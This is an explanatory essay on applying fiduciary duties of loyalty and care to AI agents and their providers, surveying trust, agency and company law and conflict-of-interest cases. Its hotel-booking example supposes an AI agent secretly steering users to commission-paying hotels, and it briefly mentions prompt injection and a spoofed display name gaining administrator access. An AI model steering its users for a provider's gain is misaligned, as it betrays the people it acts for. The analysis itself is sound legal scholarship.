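# Fiduciary duties of loyalty and care as standards for AI systems

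## What fiduciary duties are, and who would owe them when an AI acts

A fiduciary is someone who has undertaken to use discretionary power in another person's interest and therefore owes that person special legal duties. Trustees, company directors, lawyers and guardians are familiar examples. Their two main duties are loyalty, which means putting the other person's interests ahead of their own, and care, which means doing the work competently. Courts also expect fiduciaries to follow instructions, disclose what the other person needs to know, and account for the money and property they handle.

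These rules developed for people and the organisations they run. They have drawn new attention because companies now sell AI agents, which are software that takes a goal and acts on someone's behalf. OpenAI released its first, Operator, in January 2025. It could order groceries, reserve restaurant tables and book flights by typing and clicking in a web browser (Kolt 2026, *Governing AI Agents*). A person who hands such errands to software depends on its choices much as a client depends on a broker's. Legal scholars and computer scientists have therefore begun to ask whether fiduciary law could supply a standard for AI agents, and who would be responsible for meeting it.

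A family example shows what fiduciary duties are for. Suppose a woman in her eighties gives her son a power of attorney to sell her house. She cannot tell him in advance how to respond to every offer, so he decides when to advertise, what price to accept and which buyer to believe. He could sell cheaply to a friend and she might never know. The plumber who mends her boiler also works for her and may do a bad job, but he has no power over her affairs. His obligations come from the contract, and an open textbook from Boise State University explains that the parties to an ordinary contract owe each other nothing beyond its terms. The son owes more, even if he is unpaid. The Ninth Circuit's *Agent and Principal*, a model jury instruction for federal courts in the western United States, covers unpaid agents and unwritten agreements.

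### Trustees, legal agents and directors

Three bodies of law contain most of the fiduciary rules that matter here, and the mother's house could fall under any of them.

If she transfers the house to her son to hold for her grandchildren, he becomes a trustee. He legally owns the house, but he must manage it for the good of the grandchildren, who are the beneficiaries. They normally cannot give him orders or dismiss him at will.

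If she keeps the house and only authorises him to sell it, he is her agent and she is his principal, the person on whose behalf he acts. ("Legal agent" will mean this role, as distinct from the software.) The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) contains the definition American courts most often start from. Under section 1.01, agency is a fiduciary relationship that arises when the principal shows assent to the agent acting on her behalf and under her control, and the agent assents too. Section 8.01 requires the agent to act "loyally for the principal's benefit in all matters connected with the agency relationship". Section 3.10 lets the principal revoke the agent's authority at any time, even if she had agreed not to, with narrow exceptions.

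If a family company owns the house and the son sits on its board, he owes his duties as a director to the company. Directors have wide discretion in running the company. Shareholders can vote them out but do not normally tell them which offer to accept.

The same five duties apply in all three settings, but with very different force. The table gives the usual American position, though states vary. The details of each duty come later.

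| Duty | Trust | Agency | Corporate law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Strictest: beneficiaries can undo a conflicted deal even if it was fair, unless the trust's terms, a court or their own informed consent allowed it | Strict: no dealing with the principal as an adverse party, no side benefits and no competing, unless the principal gives informed consent | Looser: a conflicted deal can stand if informed, disinterested directors or shareholders approve it, or if it was fair |
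| Care | The care of a prudent trustee, including any special skill | The care, competence and diligence normal among agents in similar circumstances | Weak in practice: courts rarely second-guess an informed, disinterested decision made in good faith |
| Obedience | To the trust's terms, rather than to the beneficiaries' wishes | Strong: to the principal's lawful instructions and the limits of the agent's authority | To the law and the company's charter; no general duty to follow shareholders' orders |
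| Disclosure | Keep beneficiaries reasonably informed and answer their requests | Pass on facts that the principal would want to know | Mostly when directors ask shareholders to vote or approve |
| Accounting | Strict: separate property, full records, regular reports | Keep the principal's property apart and account for money received and spent | The company keeps the books; shareholders have limited rights to inspect them |

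Fiduciary duties are, roughly, stricter the less the protected person can do for herself. The beneficiary of a trust can hardly step in at all, while a shareholder can sell her shares or spread her money over many companies. A principal who appoints an agent falls between them. The user of an AI agent looks most like the principal, because she sets the goal and can usually switch the agent off. But if she lets it make two hundred small decisions overnight with access to her bank account, she has a principal's right of control on paper, while in practice her helplessness is closer to a beneficiary's.

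The legal sense of "agent" is also narrower than the everyday one. DeMott (2007), in *Disloyal Agents*, contrasts a broad usage, which covers anyone who performs a service with some delegated discretion, with the common-law definition, which requires the power to affect the principal's legal relations with others. Garage mechanics and architects are agents only in the broad sense. A chatbot that compares mortgages resembles the architect, while one that signs for the mortgage resembles the son with the power of attorney. If the law applied agency rules to software unchanged, it would miss much influential advice.

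### Why the duties are open-ended, and what follows a breach

Nobody can write instructions that cover everything. Kolt gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. This leaves almost every choice open, including which platforms are acceptable, what the agent must report, when it must ask for approval, and whether it may delegate to other agents. More detailed instructions would close some of these gaps, but the user would still not foresee every gap that matters.

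Fiduciary law protects people in this position with open standards, which courts apply to the facts after the event. If it relied on detailed rules, a disloyal agent would look for conduct that the rules did not mention. The legal test for an agent's permission is also an open standard. An agent has actual authority when it reasonably believes, from the principal's words and conduct, that the principal wants the act done. A son whose mother tells him to "sell the house" may infer that he can hire a photographer, but not that he can sell it at half price to someone he owes a favour, even though she never ruled that out.

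The drawback is that nobody can be sure what "loyal" or "careful" requires until courts have decided a number of similar cases. Informed consent reduces this uncertainty for the duty of loyalty. Under section 8.06 of the Restatement, a principal can permit conduct that would otherwise be disloyal if the agent acts in good faith, discloses the material facts and deals fairly. The permission must cover a specific act, or a specified type of act expected in the ordinary course of the relationship.

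LibreTexts' *Duties of Agents and Principals* lists three remedies for a principal whose agent breaches a duty: damages, recovery of the agent's profit, and rescission of the transaction. To illustrate the differences with invented figures, say the house is worth $400,000.

- The son sells it to a friend for $370,000. His mother can claim the missing $30,000 as damages.
- He sells it for the full $400,000, and the grateful buyer slips him $10,000. His mother has lost nothing, so damages would give her nothing, but she can still claim the $10,000. Lawyers call this disgorgement: an order to hand over a gain whether or not the principal suffered a loss.
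- He secretly buys the house himself. She can rescind the sale, returning the price and taking the house back, which is worth doing if its value has risen since.

Disgorgement is the most distinctive of the three. The mother will rarely find out what her son arranged with a buyer, and it is even harder for her to prove that she would have done better with someone else. Disgorgement doesn't require that proof, and it removes the son's reason for making the side deal by taking away what he gained. It also gives a practical reason to care who the fiduciary is when software does the work. If a merchant pays for a favourable place in an AI agent's recommendations, the money goes to a company rather than to the agent, and the user can recover it through disgorgement only if that company owes her the duty.

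### A duty on the provider, or a target for the software

"Fiduciary AI" can therefore mean two things. The first is a legal duty on the provider, the company that trains, deploys or runs the AI agent. Sometimes one company trains the model and another builds a product on it. The second is a goal for engineers, who train and test the system to act as a loyal and careful human agent would. The NYU Information Law Institute's *AI and Accountability* page describes research along both lines. One project is about how to verify that AI systems comply with existing fiduciary duties, and another is about how expanded duties might address problems such as platforms' conflicts of interest.

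A program's good behaviour and its provider's legal duty can each exist without the other. A travel agent program might pick the best flight for its user every time although its provider has promised her nothing, and she would have no claim if the next software update ended that behaviour. Conversely, a provider might owe her the full duty but run a clumsy program that picks a bad flight, in which case she has a claim. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a position paper submitted to a 2026 machine-learning conference, makes a similar distinction, saying that developers can program a system to act "dutifully" but that the programming does not create a legal duty.

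A court hearing a fiduciary claim looks back at one transaction and asks whether the principal got what the fiduciary owed her, whereas a developer testing an AI agent runs thousands of simulated tasks before release and measures how often it fails. If the agent steers one user in a thousand towards a sponsor's worse product, the developer may regard the test as a success, but that user would have a complete claim against a human broker who did the same. Hardly anyone sues over a hotel room that cost four dollars too much, though. For the small errands people are most likely to delegate, building good behaviour into the agent may protect them better than a right to compensation afterwards.

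### Who would owe the duty

The program is a poor candidate to owe fiduciary duties. *Agents Aren't Agents* points out that AI systems cannot form agreements, hold property or forfeit a licence, so a court would have nothing to enforce a judgment against. Some scholars have proposed legal personhood as a solution, which Shruti Rajagopalan rejects in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). She argues that for two thousand years the law has recognised persons that are not human beings, from the Roman *universitas* (a corporate body) to the modern company, the Hindu idol, the waqf (an Islamic endowment) and the river. Each acted through human officeholders whom the law could find, question, prosecute and replace. Calling an AI agent a person would not by itself provide such an officeholder. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, separate legal status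 from attribution (whose conduct the law considers an act to be) and conclude that attribution can solve the practical problem without personhood.

Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, offer the most developed account of how attribution might work. Much of the law makes liability depend on intent, and AI programs do not have intentions as people do, so a company might escape liability by having software do something for which an employee would have been liable. Ayres and Balkin propose objective standards, which lawyers already use when they cannot know what someone was thinking. The law can presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or it can hold conduct to a standard such as reasonable care, regardless of intent. Where the law does protect people by asking what they actually intended,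 as in some free-speech cases, it does so largely to avoid deterring lawful speech. That reason does not apply to a program, which has no such liberty to protect.

The people and companies that design, train, host or use the program would have to meet the standard, and how much each owes would depend on its role. In Ayres and Balkin's example of a defamatory chatbot, one company pretrains the model, another fine-tunes it and a third offers it to the public, much as different companies make the parts of a car. Ayres and Balkin also propose that nobody should get a lighter duty by replacing a human agent with an artificial one. A company that uses AI for fiduciary functions would therefore owe its clients the highest care, and would have to train and maintain the program accordingly.

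This approach works best where a fiduciary already exists. An investment adviser who replaces an analyst with a language model still owes the same duties to the same clients. It is less useful for a general-purpose assistant, because someone must first decide whether sorting a person's email or booking her holidays is a fiduciary function. Reasonable risk reduction also falls short of loyalty, because a company can take every reasonable precaution against harm and still favour whichever partner pays it most in its recommendations.

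In Ayres and Balkin's scheme, the user of an AI agent also bears risk, because she is in the position of the principal and cannot escape a contract by pleading that she did not know what the agent was doing. They cite a Connecticut statute under which electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual was aware of it. If software can bind her this way, she has a strong reason to want someone to owe her a duty in return.

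### Three obstacles

*AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* (Cheong, Hua and colleagues, 2026) makes the fullest case against applying agency law to AI. It identifies three obstacles: the relationship has no clear parties, AI agents cannot perform the duties, and the mechanisms that enforce the duties do not work on software.

Agency law presupposes a pair, one principal and one agent. The behaviour of an AI agent depends on the company that trained the model, the host that serves it, the developer that wraps it in tools and standing instructions, and the user who types the request. None of these on its own fits the role of legal agent, and the user has no contract with most of them. *Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier version of the same paper, works through examples, and the answers come out differently each time:

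- A user asks ChatGPT to find the cheapest flights. No agency arises, because the program does nothing that affects third parties.
- A user tells Alaska Airlines' own AI agent to book a seat to Seattle for under $300. If anyone is the principal here it is the airline, and the user is the third party on the other side of the deal.
- A novelist signs up with an imaginary literary agency, LitAI, whose software pitches her book to publishers. She may have a legal agent, and it is the company.
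- A user has the coding tool Cursor update his blog automatically. The paper finds no agency, since Cursor works under his name rather than its own.

The last answer is doubtful. An assistant who signs letters in her employer's name is a standard example of a legal agent, so whose name appears does not settle the matter. The paper also considers treating the software as a subagent, an agent appointed by another agent to do part of the work. It rejects the idea because a subagent must answer personally to the principal and put her interests above those of the appointing agent, and AI systems do neither. The remaining option is to make the service provider the legal agent, with full responsibility for what its software does.

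Having many parties is nothing new. Cheong and colleagues accept that human agency often involves organisations, subagents and intermediaries, and that the law copes by treating each link as a relationship between two parties. The Restatement lets one agent act for several principals in the same transaction if it tells each of them. Two features of AI agents have no good human parallel. The provider shapes the agent's reasoning from within, through training and through instructions that the user cannot see, and outsiders can do something similar by planting text in a document that the agent reads (prompt injection). An estate agent may take a bribe, but a stranger cannot rewrite her judgment by leaving her a note. These differences are a good reason for the law to name one company that must answer to the user, and they do little to support the conclusion that nobody should.

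Cheong and colleagues argue that each duty depends on something AI agents lack. Loyalty requires an agent free of hidden upstream interests, disclosure requires one that knows its own state, care requires an established profession to measure it against, and obedience requires an agent that can tell who is giving the orders. On obedience, they cite a case documented by Natalie Shapira and others in which a false display name was enough to gain administrator access. They acknowledge that the failures they collect reflect the systems of the time and may look different within a year.

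The failures count directly against the claim that present systems meet the behavioural target. Even if the evidence is accepted in full, it does not release anyone from the legal duty, because a trustee who acts carelessly breaches the duty of care but still owes it. The failures suggest that a provider that accepted a legal duty today would often be in breach, and would have to include the cost of breaches in its prices, limit what its agent may do, or stay out of the market.

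Enforcement is the remaining obstacle. Human agents behave partly because they have money, reputations and freedom to lose, and software has none of these. Kolt also doubts that incentives, monitoring and enforcement will work well on AI agents. The provider could be held liable instead. If the provider itself owes the user loyalty and care, she can sue it for its own breach, and it hardly matters whether the software stayed within the scope of its "employment". That scope is central to *respondeat superior*, the usual doctrine for holding one party liable in another's place. It makes employers liable for injuries to third parties when employees commit wrongs within the scope of their employment. Cheong and colleagues find that the doctrine fits AI badly. Courts define the scope of employment partly by human failings and private motives, so that drunkenness may fall within a sailor's employment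 but outside a truck driver's, and software has no such failings or motives.

Proof is a harder problem. Without records of the instructions and training behind a bad result, a court cannot tell whether it came from poor testing, a risk the company knowingly took, or a deliberate trade-off to prevent something worse. Cheong and colleagues suggest strict liability for certain kinds of harm, legal presumptions against whichever party holds the evidence, and logs that show when a provider's rules overrode a user's instructions.

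### The law as it stands

As of late November 2026, no settled law makes the providers of today's AI systems general fiduciaries of their users. Cheong and colleagues say that people who delegate to AI agents now do not enter an agency relationship in the legal sense and get none of its protections. Professionals who already owe fiduciary duties keep them when they use AI, but those duties do not protect most consumers of general-purpose assistants.

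Legislators have preferred specific obligations. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counts a dozen states with statutes on companion chatbots, nine of which take effect only in 2027. The statutes cover disclosure that the user is talking to an AI, safeguards for minors, protocols for users in crisis, and false claims to offer licensed professional services. New York went further on 28 October, banning a dozen kinds of chatbot behaviour towards under-18s, effective in January (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Plaintiffs have also used older law. Eight states sued OpenAI in October under consumer-protection law, and *When AI causes harm* (Yahoudai, 2026) reports that people suing over chatbots and mental-health crises rely on negligence and product liability.

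The AI AGENT Act, a bill before Congress, would put AI agents under fiduciary-style duties that users could not waive, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Another bill, which Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on 1 October, would expose those who build and run agents to civil and criminal liability when the agents hack into other systems. Providers' contracts, however, are shifting responsibility to customers. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) quotes one large provider's new commercial terms, which make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. A legal agent could not use such a broad clause to obtain consent to its own disloyalty, because section 8.06 requires consent to specific acts or types of act. That rule protects only people who have a legal agent, and for now, users of AI agents usually do not.

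## Conflicts of interest: forbid them, or judge the result?

Suppose the provider of an AI travel agent owed its users a duty of loyalty but received commission from some hotels. It would earn money from a booking at one of those hotels whether or not the hotel suited the user. The law could forbid such bookings, or it could allow them and let a court examine afterwards whether the user got a good deal. Trust law has traditionally forbidden such conflicts, while under company law courts now mostly review them. Lawyers still argue over which approach protects people better.

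### Honest fiduciaries who had to pay

The strict approach has two rules. Under the no-conflict rule, a fiduciary may not act when his own interest, or a duty he owes to someone else, conflicts with his duty to the principal, unless she consents. Under the no-profit rule, he may not keep an unauthorised gain made through his position, even if the principal lost nothing.

Both rules have their classic source in *Keech v Sandford*, an English case of 1726. A trustee held the lease of Romford market for a child. Before it expired, he asked the landlord to renew it for the child, but the landlord refused because he could not enforce a lease against an infant in the usual way. The trustee then took the new lease for himself. The child had lost nothing in the ordinary sense, since he could never have had the new lease. Lord Chancellor King still ordered the trustee to hold it for the child and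 hand over the profits. He admitted that it might seem hard that the trustee was "the only person of all mankind who might not have the lease", but he reasoned that if trustees could take whatever a landlord refused to renew, few would press hard for a renewal.

*Boardman v Phipps*, reported in 1967, is harder to defend. A family trust owned just over a quarter of the shares in a private company. Boardman, a solicitor acting for the trust, worked out a plan with one of the family to reorganise the company and sell part of it. The plan needed more shares, which the trust declined to buy, so the two men bought them themselves, using information they had picked up while representing the trust. Every shareholder gained, including the trust. The House of Lords made the two men hand over the profit on their own shares, though it allowed Boardman generous payment for his work. The Yale law professor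 Langbein (2005) points out in *Questioning the Trust Law Duty of Loyalty* that the trust would have been worse off if they had avoided the conflict.

In 2025 the UK Supreme Court declined to soften the rule. Three men had diverted a business opportunity from the companies they worked for and made about $170 million from it, according to Blackstone Chambers' *Rukhadze and others v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another* (2025), a notice from a set of barristers. They argued that a fiduciary should not have to hand over a profit he could have made without breaching his duty, but all seven judges dismissed the appeal. The court's press summary, *Rukhadze and others v Recovery Partners GP Ltd and another* (2025), gives the majority's reasons. The profits belong to the principal from the moment the fiduciary makes them, and the rule deters disloyalty because the fiduciary knows he will have to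 pay. A court can make the rule less harsh by allowing him something for his work and skill, and here the allowance was 25%. Lord Leggatt agreed with the result but preferred a narrower rule, under which the fiduciary gives up a profit only if his breach caused it.

A travel provider would raise the defence that the majority rejected, arguing that the hotel was the best choice anyway, so the commission made no difference. If the provider were an English fiduciary, it could not keep the commission on that basis.

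### No further inquiry

In American trust law the strict approach is called the sole-interest rule. Section 802 of the Uniform Trust Code, a model statute that most states have adopted in some form, requires a trustee to administer the trust "solely in the interests of the beneficiaries". If a trustee buys a house from the trust, a challenge runs as follows:

1. The beneficiary proves that the trustee dealt with trust property for his own account. She does not have to prove a loss, a low price or bad faith.
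2. The trustee may show that one of the exceptions applies.
3. If none does, the court presumes that the conflict affected the sale, and the trustee cannot rebut the presumption. Evidence that he paid a fair price is irrelevant. Lawyers call this the "no further inquiry" rule.
4. The beneficiary lets the sale stand or rescinds it, whichever suits her once she knows how the price of the house has moved. She can also claim disgorgement and damages.

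The last step gives the beneficiary a free option at the trustee's expense, and a well-advised trustee will therefore not bid at all.

There are three main exceptions. The person who set up the trust can authorise the conflict, expressly or by choosing a trustee who obviously has one, such as a son who will inherit whatever his widowed mother does not spend. A beneficiary can consent if she knows the material facts. A court can approve the sale in advance, but only if the sale is in the beneficiary's best interest. The Code adds two narrower exceptions, for beneficiaries who sue too late and for contracts the trustee made before taking the job.

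Legislatures have also exempted whole classes of transactions. A bank that acts as trustee can deposit trust money with itself, charge a reasonable fee, and invest the trust in mutual funds run by its own affiliates. Investing in affiliated funds is the closest legal precedent for a hotel chain that pays the travel agent, because the purchases are frequent, the products are standardised and anyone can compare prices. Section 802(f) removes the presumption of conflict for these investments, but the trustee must still invest prudently and must tell beneficiaries about certain payments every year. A trustee who keeps trust money in an affiliated fund that is persistently and materially worse than its competitors still commits a breach.

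Trust law treats commissions from outsiders more harshly than fees from the trust itself. If a trustee who is also an insurance agent insures the trust's property and the insurer pays him a commission, he must hand it over to the trust, because otherwise he would be tempted to choose the insurer that pays him. If the trust pays him a reasonable fee for the extra work, he can usually keep it. Langbein finds the distinction rather weak, since the temptation to hire oneself is similar in both cases. It makes more sense for a travel agent, because the user sees the fee she pays and can compare it with other providers' fees, but she may never learn about a payment from the hotel.

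### Langbein's proposal and Leslie's reply

Langbein would keep the presumption against a conflicted trustee but let him rebut it. Under this best-interest standard, a conflicted deal would stand if the trustee proved that he acted prudently and in the beneficiary's best interest. He would be judged by what a prudent trustee would have thought at the time, so sincerity alone would not be enough.

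His cases show the harm the present rule can do. In *Gleeson* (Illinois, 1955), a landowner died fifteen days before planting, with no lease agreed for the year. Her trustee had been renting the land, so he renewed his own lease rather than risk leaving the field empty. The court made him give the trust his profit on the crop, although he had acted in good faith and told two of the beneficiaries beforehand. In *Kilmer* (New York, 1946), an executor wanted to hold out for a better offer on a building. His colleagues agreed on condition that he buy it himself at the existing price if the better offer fell through. It did, the other buyer did not come back, and he had to buy. Years later the beneficiaries had the sale undone, even though the judge had no doubt that the price was fair, and that result encourages other executors to take the first offer rather than wait for a better one.

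Most of Langbein's argument concerns evidence. English judges settled the sole-interest rule around 1800, when the Court of Chancery could hardly find out what had happened in a disputed sale. Parties put written questions to each witness once, before knowing any of the answers, and nobody cross-examined them in court. The court had good reason to refuse an inquiry it could not carry out. Modern courts can order a trustee to produce his files and can question him under oath, and professional trustees keep detailed records. Langbein also observes that courts already apply the best-interest test whenever a trustee asks for approval in advance, and that exceptions to the sole-interest rule now cover most of what professional trustees do.

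He would still ban some conflicts. Certain incentives are so perverse and hard to detect that a ban is cheaper, as with an athlete who bets on his own team's games. A dentist who recommends a crown and then sells it also has a conflict, but requiring every patient to see a second dentist would cost more than the unnecessary crowns. Whether an AI travel agent is more like the athlete or the dentist depends on how much it would steer its users and how much of that steering anyone would catch.

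Leslie (2005), a professor at Cardozo School of Law, defended the old rule. She and Langbein disagree largely about who can monitor the trustee, since the person who created the trust is often dead and the beneficiaries may be children. Langbein relies partly on the lawyers who draft trusts, since they deal with the same banks repeatedly and would notice a bad one. Leslie suspects that those lawyers want the banks to send them business. If she is right, beneficiaries need a rule they can enforce cheaply, and proving that the trustee had a stake in a sale is far cheaper than contesting whether the sale was prudent. Langbein concedes part of this, and would make the trustee pay the beneficiary's reasonable legal costs if the trustee could prudently have asked a court first and did not.

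They also differ over amateur trustees. Langbein expects his defence to help mainly family members who did not know that they could ask a court for approval. Leslie replies that courts already spare amateurs, although in the cases she cites they did so through recognised exceptions, such as finding that the trust's creator had impliedly authorised the deal. This part of the debate has little bearing on AI agents, because the companies that sell them have lawyers. Leslie's argument about monitoring seems stronger for AI agents than for trusts, because the beneficiary of a trust managed by a bank receives regular accounts, while a traveller who books through an AI agent sees only the chosen hotel and a confirmation number.

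*Liberty in Loyalty* offers a different defence of the strict rules, one that does not depend on evidence. It draws on a republican theory of liberty, which holds that it is wrong for someone to be exposed to another person's unchecked power, however kindly that power is used. On this view, a user whose agent may be taking money from hotels has a complaint even if every booking turns out well. Better records would not resolve her complaint unless she, or someone acting for her, could use them to stop the agent.

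Agency law has already moved some way towards Langbein's view. Under section 114(d) of the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, an agent who acts with care, competence and diligence for the principal's best interest is not liable "solely because the agent also benefits" (quoted in a JD Supra commentary that deplores the trend). The son who sells his mother's house under a power of attorney may therefore have more room to benefit from the sale in a state that has adopted the Act than under the common law. The provision was written for relatives who stand to inherit, and it would be a poor model for a company that takes commission from strangers.

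### How company law handles the same problem

Company law once applied the trust rule to directors but later abandoned it. Directors are often suppliers, lenders or customers of their company, and some of those deals are good for it. A board also has other members who can decide without the conflicted director, and shareholders who distrust the result can sell their shares. Langbein describes these differences fairly, and they count against copying the corporate approach for consumers. A travel agent's user can switch to a competitor, but only if she learns that she has a reason to.

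Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, developed the best-known test for judging conflicts of interest in court. *Weinberger v UOP* (1983) arose when Signal, which owned 50.5% of UOP, bought out the other shareholders at $21 a share. Two UOP directors who also worked for Signal had used UOP's information to prepare a study, never shown to UOP's outside directors, which concluded that the purchase would be a good investment for Signal at any price up to $24. The Delaware Supreme Court held that a party on both sides of a deal must prove its "entire fairness", and that Signal had not done so. Entire fairness requires both a fair price and fair dealing, which covers how the parties timed, negotiated, disclosed and approved the deal.

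In *Weinberger* the hidden study mattered as much as the price. A court could apply the same test to a booking agent. If the court looked only at fair price, it would clear a provider whose hotel cost the same as its neighbours. To assess fair dealing, it would also have to look at which hotels the agent considered, what the agent told the user, and whether the agent hid a cheaper room it had found.

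Trials on entire fairness are expensive, and in March 2025 Delaware's legislature made them easier to avoid by amending section 144 of its corporation statute. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026) reports that the change was widely viewed as an effort to win back companies that were thinking of moving to other states. Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026) explains that earlier decisions, notably *Match Group*, had widened entire fairness review of deals with controlling shareholders. Under the amendment, a controlling shareholder's deal is safe from equitable relief and damages if either an informed committee of disinterested directors or the disinterested shareholders approve it. A deal that takes the company private needs both approvals. A deal without the required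 approval can still stand if it is fair.

On 27 February 2026, in *Rutledge v Clearway Energy Group*, the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously upheld the amendments against a shareholder's challenge. The court answered two questions, which Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* sets out. It held that the legislature had not unconstitutionally taken away the Court of Chancery's power to do equity, and that the legislature could remove claims that had already arisen. Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026) advises getting the approvals.

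Delaware has thus gone further than Langbein proposed for trusts. He would have a court decide whether a conflicted deal was good for the beneficiary, but a Delaware court that finds a valid approval does not consider that question. For an AI agent, the equivalent would be an independent reviewer whose approval of a booking ended the user's right to complain, and it is hard to see who that would be. The user could approve each booking herself, but she would be relying on the agent's own account of the alternatives. A second AI model could check the first, but if the same provider trained both, it would be less independent than a director's colleagues on the board, who already tend to be lenient with a fellow director.

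### A hotel agent that earns commission

To compare the costs of the two rules, suppose an AI agent makes 100 hotel bookings, and one hotel in each city pays the provider a commission. In 15 of the bookings, the affiliated hotel is the best choice and saves the user $20 over the next best. In the other 85, another hotel is better.

Suppose an affiliated hotel is the better choice for 15 of an AI agent's 100 users, by $20 each. A flat ban on affiliated bookings costs those users $300 in total. If the law permits these bookings, users keep the $300, but the agent may also send some of the other 85 users to the affiliated hotel. If each user steered this way loses $25 and never notices, 12 such bookings cancel the benefit. The ban is therefore better for users once the agent steers more than 12 of the 85, or about 14%.

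The comparison changes if someone checks the bookings and makes the provider refund the $25 when it has steered a user. The table shows the total gain or loss to users from permitting conflicts of interest instead of banning them.

| Users steered, out of 85 | No steering caught | Half caught | Nine in ten caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +$300 | +$300 | +$300 |
| 12 | $0 | +$150 | +$270 |
| 40 | −$700 | −$200 | +$200 |
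| 85 | −$1,825 | −$762.50 | +$87.50 |

If the checks catch more than about 86% of steering, users do better under permission even when the agent tries to steer every one of them. But the checks have to be cheap, because spending $20 to verify each affiliated booking would use up the whole benefit of the 15 good ones. A lawsuit over a single booking would cost too much, and the only other check in Langbein's scheme is asking a court in advance.

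The ban may also cost more than $300. If commissions let the provider charge users $1 less per booking, a ban costs another $100 and the break-even point rises from 12 steered bookings to 16. Langbein makes the same kind of argument for letting trustees sell financial services to their own trusts. (He disclosed that he had worked as a consultant for a large mutual fund company.)

The example assumes that steering affects a few bookings at a time, as it would with a tempted human agent. With software, one change to a ranking formula can affect every booking that night. The number of steered bookings is therefore more likely to be near 0 or 85 than near 12, and the choice between a ban and permission depends on how likely the provider is to make the change. With nobody checking, full steering causes a loss of 85 × $25 = $2,125, so the ban is better if that likelihood is above about 14%. People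 who think it is lower will prefer permission, but it could easily be higher for a provider under pressure to raise revenue.

If the provider can hand over the money, the no-profit rule is better than either forbidding the conflict or judging the result. Applied as it is to the trustee who sells insurance, the rule would let the agent book the affiliated hotel in the 15 good cases and credit the commission to the user. The provider could charge her an open fee for the service. Users would keep the $300, and the provider would earn no commission by steering them. This works for cash commissions, but much less well if the provider owns the hotel, because its profit is then part of the room price, or if the hotel chain repays the provider by buying its other products.

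### What logs and re-runs can prove

Langbein's argument from better evidence is stronger for software in one respect. Nobody could test which tenant the trustee in *Gleeson* would have chosen if he had not been a tenant himself, but an auditor can run nearly that test on a booking agent. She takes 100 logged requests, with the hotels and prices the agent saw at the time, and reruns them without the commission information. If the agent chose the affiliated hotel 27 times originally and 15 times on the rerun, the commission probably moved about 12 bookings. Chance could shift the count by several, so she would repeat each request many times, which costs little.

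The re-run also provides evidence for the defence that the UK Supreme Court refused to recognise. If a provider's agent makes the same choices without the commission data, the provider can show that the commission changed nothing. Under Langbein's standard, that evidence would help to rebut the presumption. In English law it would not affect whether the provider keeps the money, because the majority in *Rukhadze* relied on the certainty of having to pay rather than on any difficulty of proof.

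Re-running the agent doesn't reveal steering that happened before it started choosing. If the provider trained the model on examples that favour one chain, a re-run without the commission data will give the same result, because the preference is attached to the chain's name. The auditor could disguise the names, but that would also remove what the model legitimately knows about which hotels are noisy. If the search tool left out a better hotel, the log won't include it, so the auditor has to search the market herself, after prices have changed.

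Some bookings have no right answer to compare the agent's choice with. A user who asks for "somewhere nice near the conference" has not said how much a quieter room is worth to her, and an agent that favours its affiliate can almost always give a plausible reason for its choice. The example's $20 and $25 are simple figures because they are invented. In practice, an auditor could more easily measure how often the commission changed the agent's choice than how much worse off those changes left users.

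The provider also holds the evidence. It can delete logs, and it may have retired the version of the model that made the booking. In trust law, courts resolve doubts against a trustee who has not kept proper accounts. If courts treated providers the same way, a provider that could not reproduce a disputed booking would lose the commission on it without further inquiry. This would give providers a reason to keep good records, and the strict rule would still apply to bookings that nobody can check.

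## Does loyalty only forbid conflicts, or also require helping?

A travel provider that takes no commissions and owns no hotels satisfies both the no-conflict rule and the no-profit rule. Its AI agent could still book the first room it found, or forget to book one. The user would have reason to complain, but lawyers disagree about whether the agent's conduct would be disloyal. On the prohibitive (or "proscriptive") reading, loyalty only forbids conduct, and any obligation to be useful comes from contract or from the duty of care. On the prescriptive reading, loyalty also requires the fiduciary to pursue the principal's good.

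Whether a failure to help breaches loyalty or only care affects what the principal can recover, because disgorgement and the other special remedies of fiduciary law are not usually available for mere carelessness. It also affects whether a developer would build an agent that avoids a list of forbidden acts or one that works out what would benefit the user and does it.

### Loyalty as a set of prohibitions

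In 1988 an English solicitor named Mothew acted for a couple buying a house for £73,000 and for the building society lending them £59,000. The society had told him to report any second mortgage. The couple had arranged to secure an old bank debt of £3,350 on the new house, but Mothew overlooked this and confirmed that they were not borrowing elsewhere. The couple defaulted, and the society lost money when it sold the house.

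In *Bristol and West Building Society v Mothew* (1996), Mothew admitted negligence and breach of contract. To win damages for these, the society had to show that it would have refused the loan if it had known about the debt, and Mothew disputed that it would have. The society therefore also accused him of breach of trust and of fiduciary duty, arguing that those claims did not require it to show this. The Court of Appeal held that his honest oversight was not disloyal. Lord Justice Millett observed that a servant who loyally does his incompetent best does not breach his fiduciary duty.

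Millett also listed what loyalty involves. A fiduciary must act in good faith, not profit from his position, avoid conflicts, and not act for his own or a third person's benefit without informed consent. All of these except good faith are prohibitions.

Australian judges went further in *Breen v. Williams* (1996). Julie Breen, who had joined an American class action against the manufacturer of her breast implants, asked Dr Williams, a surgeon who had operated on her, for copies of his records. He would release them only if she gave up any claim over his treatment. She argued, among other things, that he owed her a fiduciary duty to let her see them, but the High Court dismissed her appeal. Justices Gaudron and McHugh said that fiduciary law forbids unauthorised benefits and conflicts of interest, and does not otherwise require a fiduciary to act in the other person's interests.

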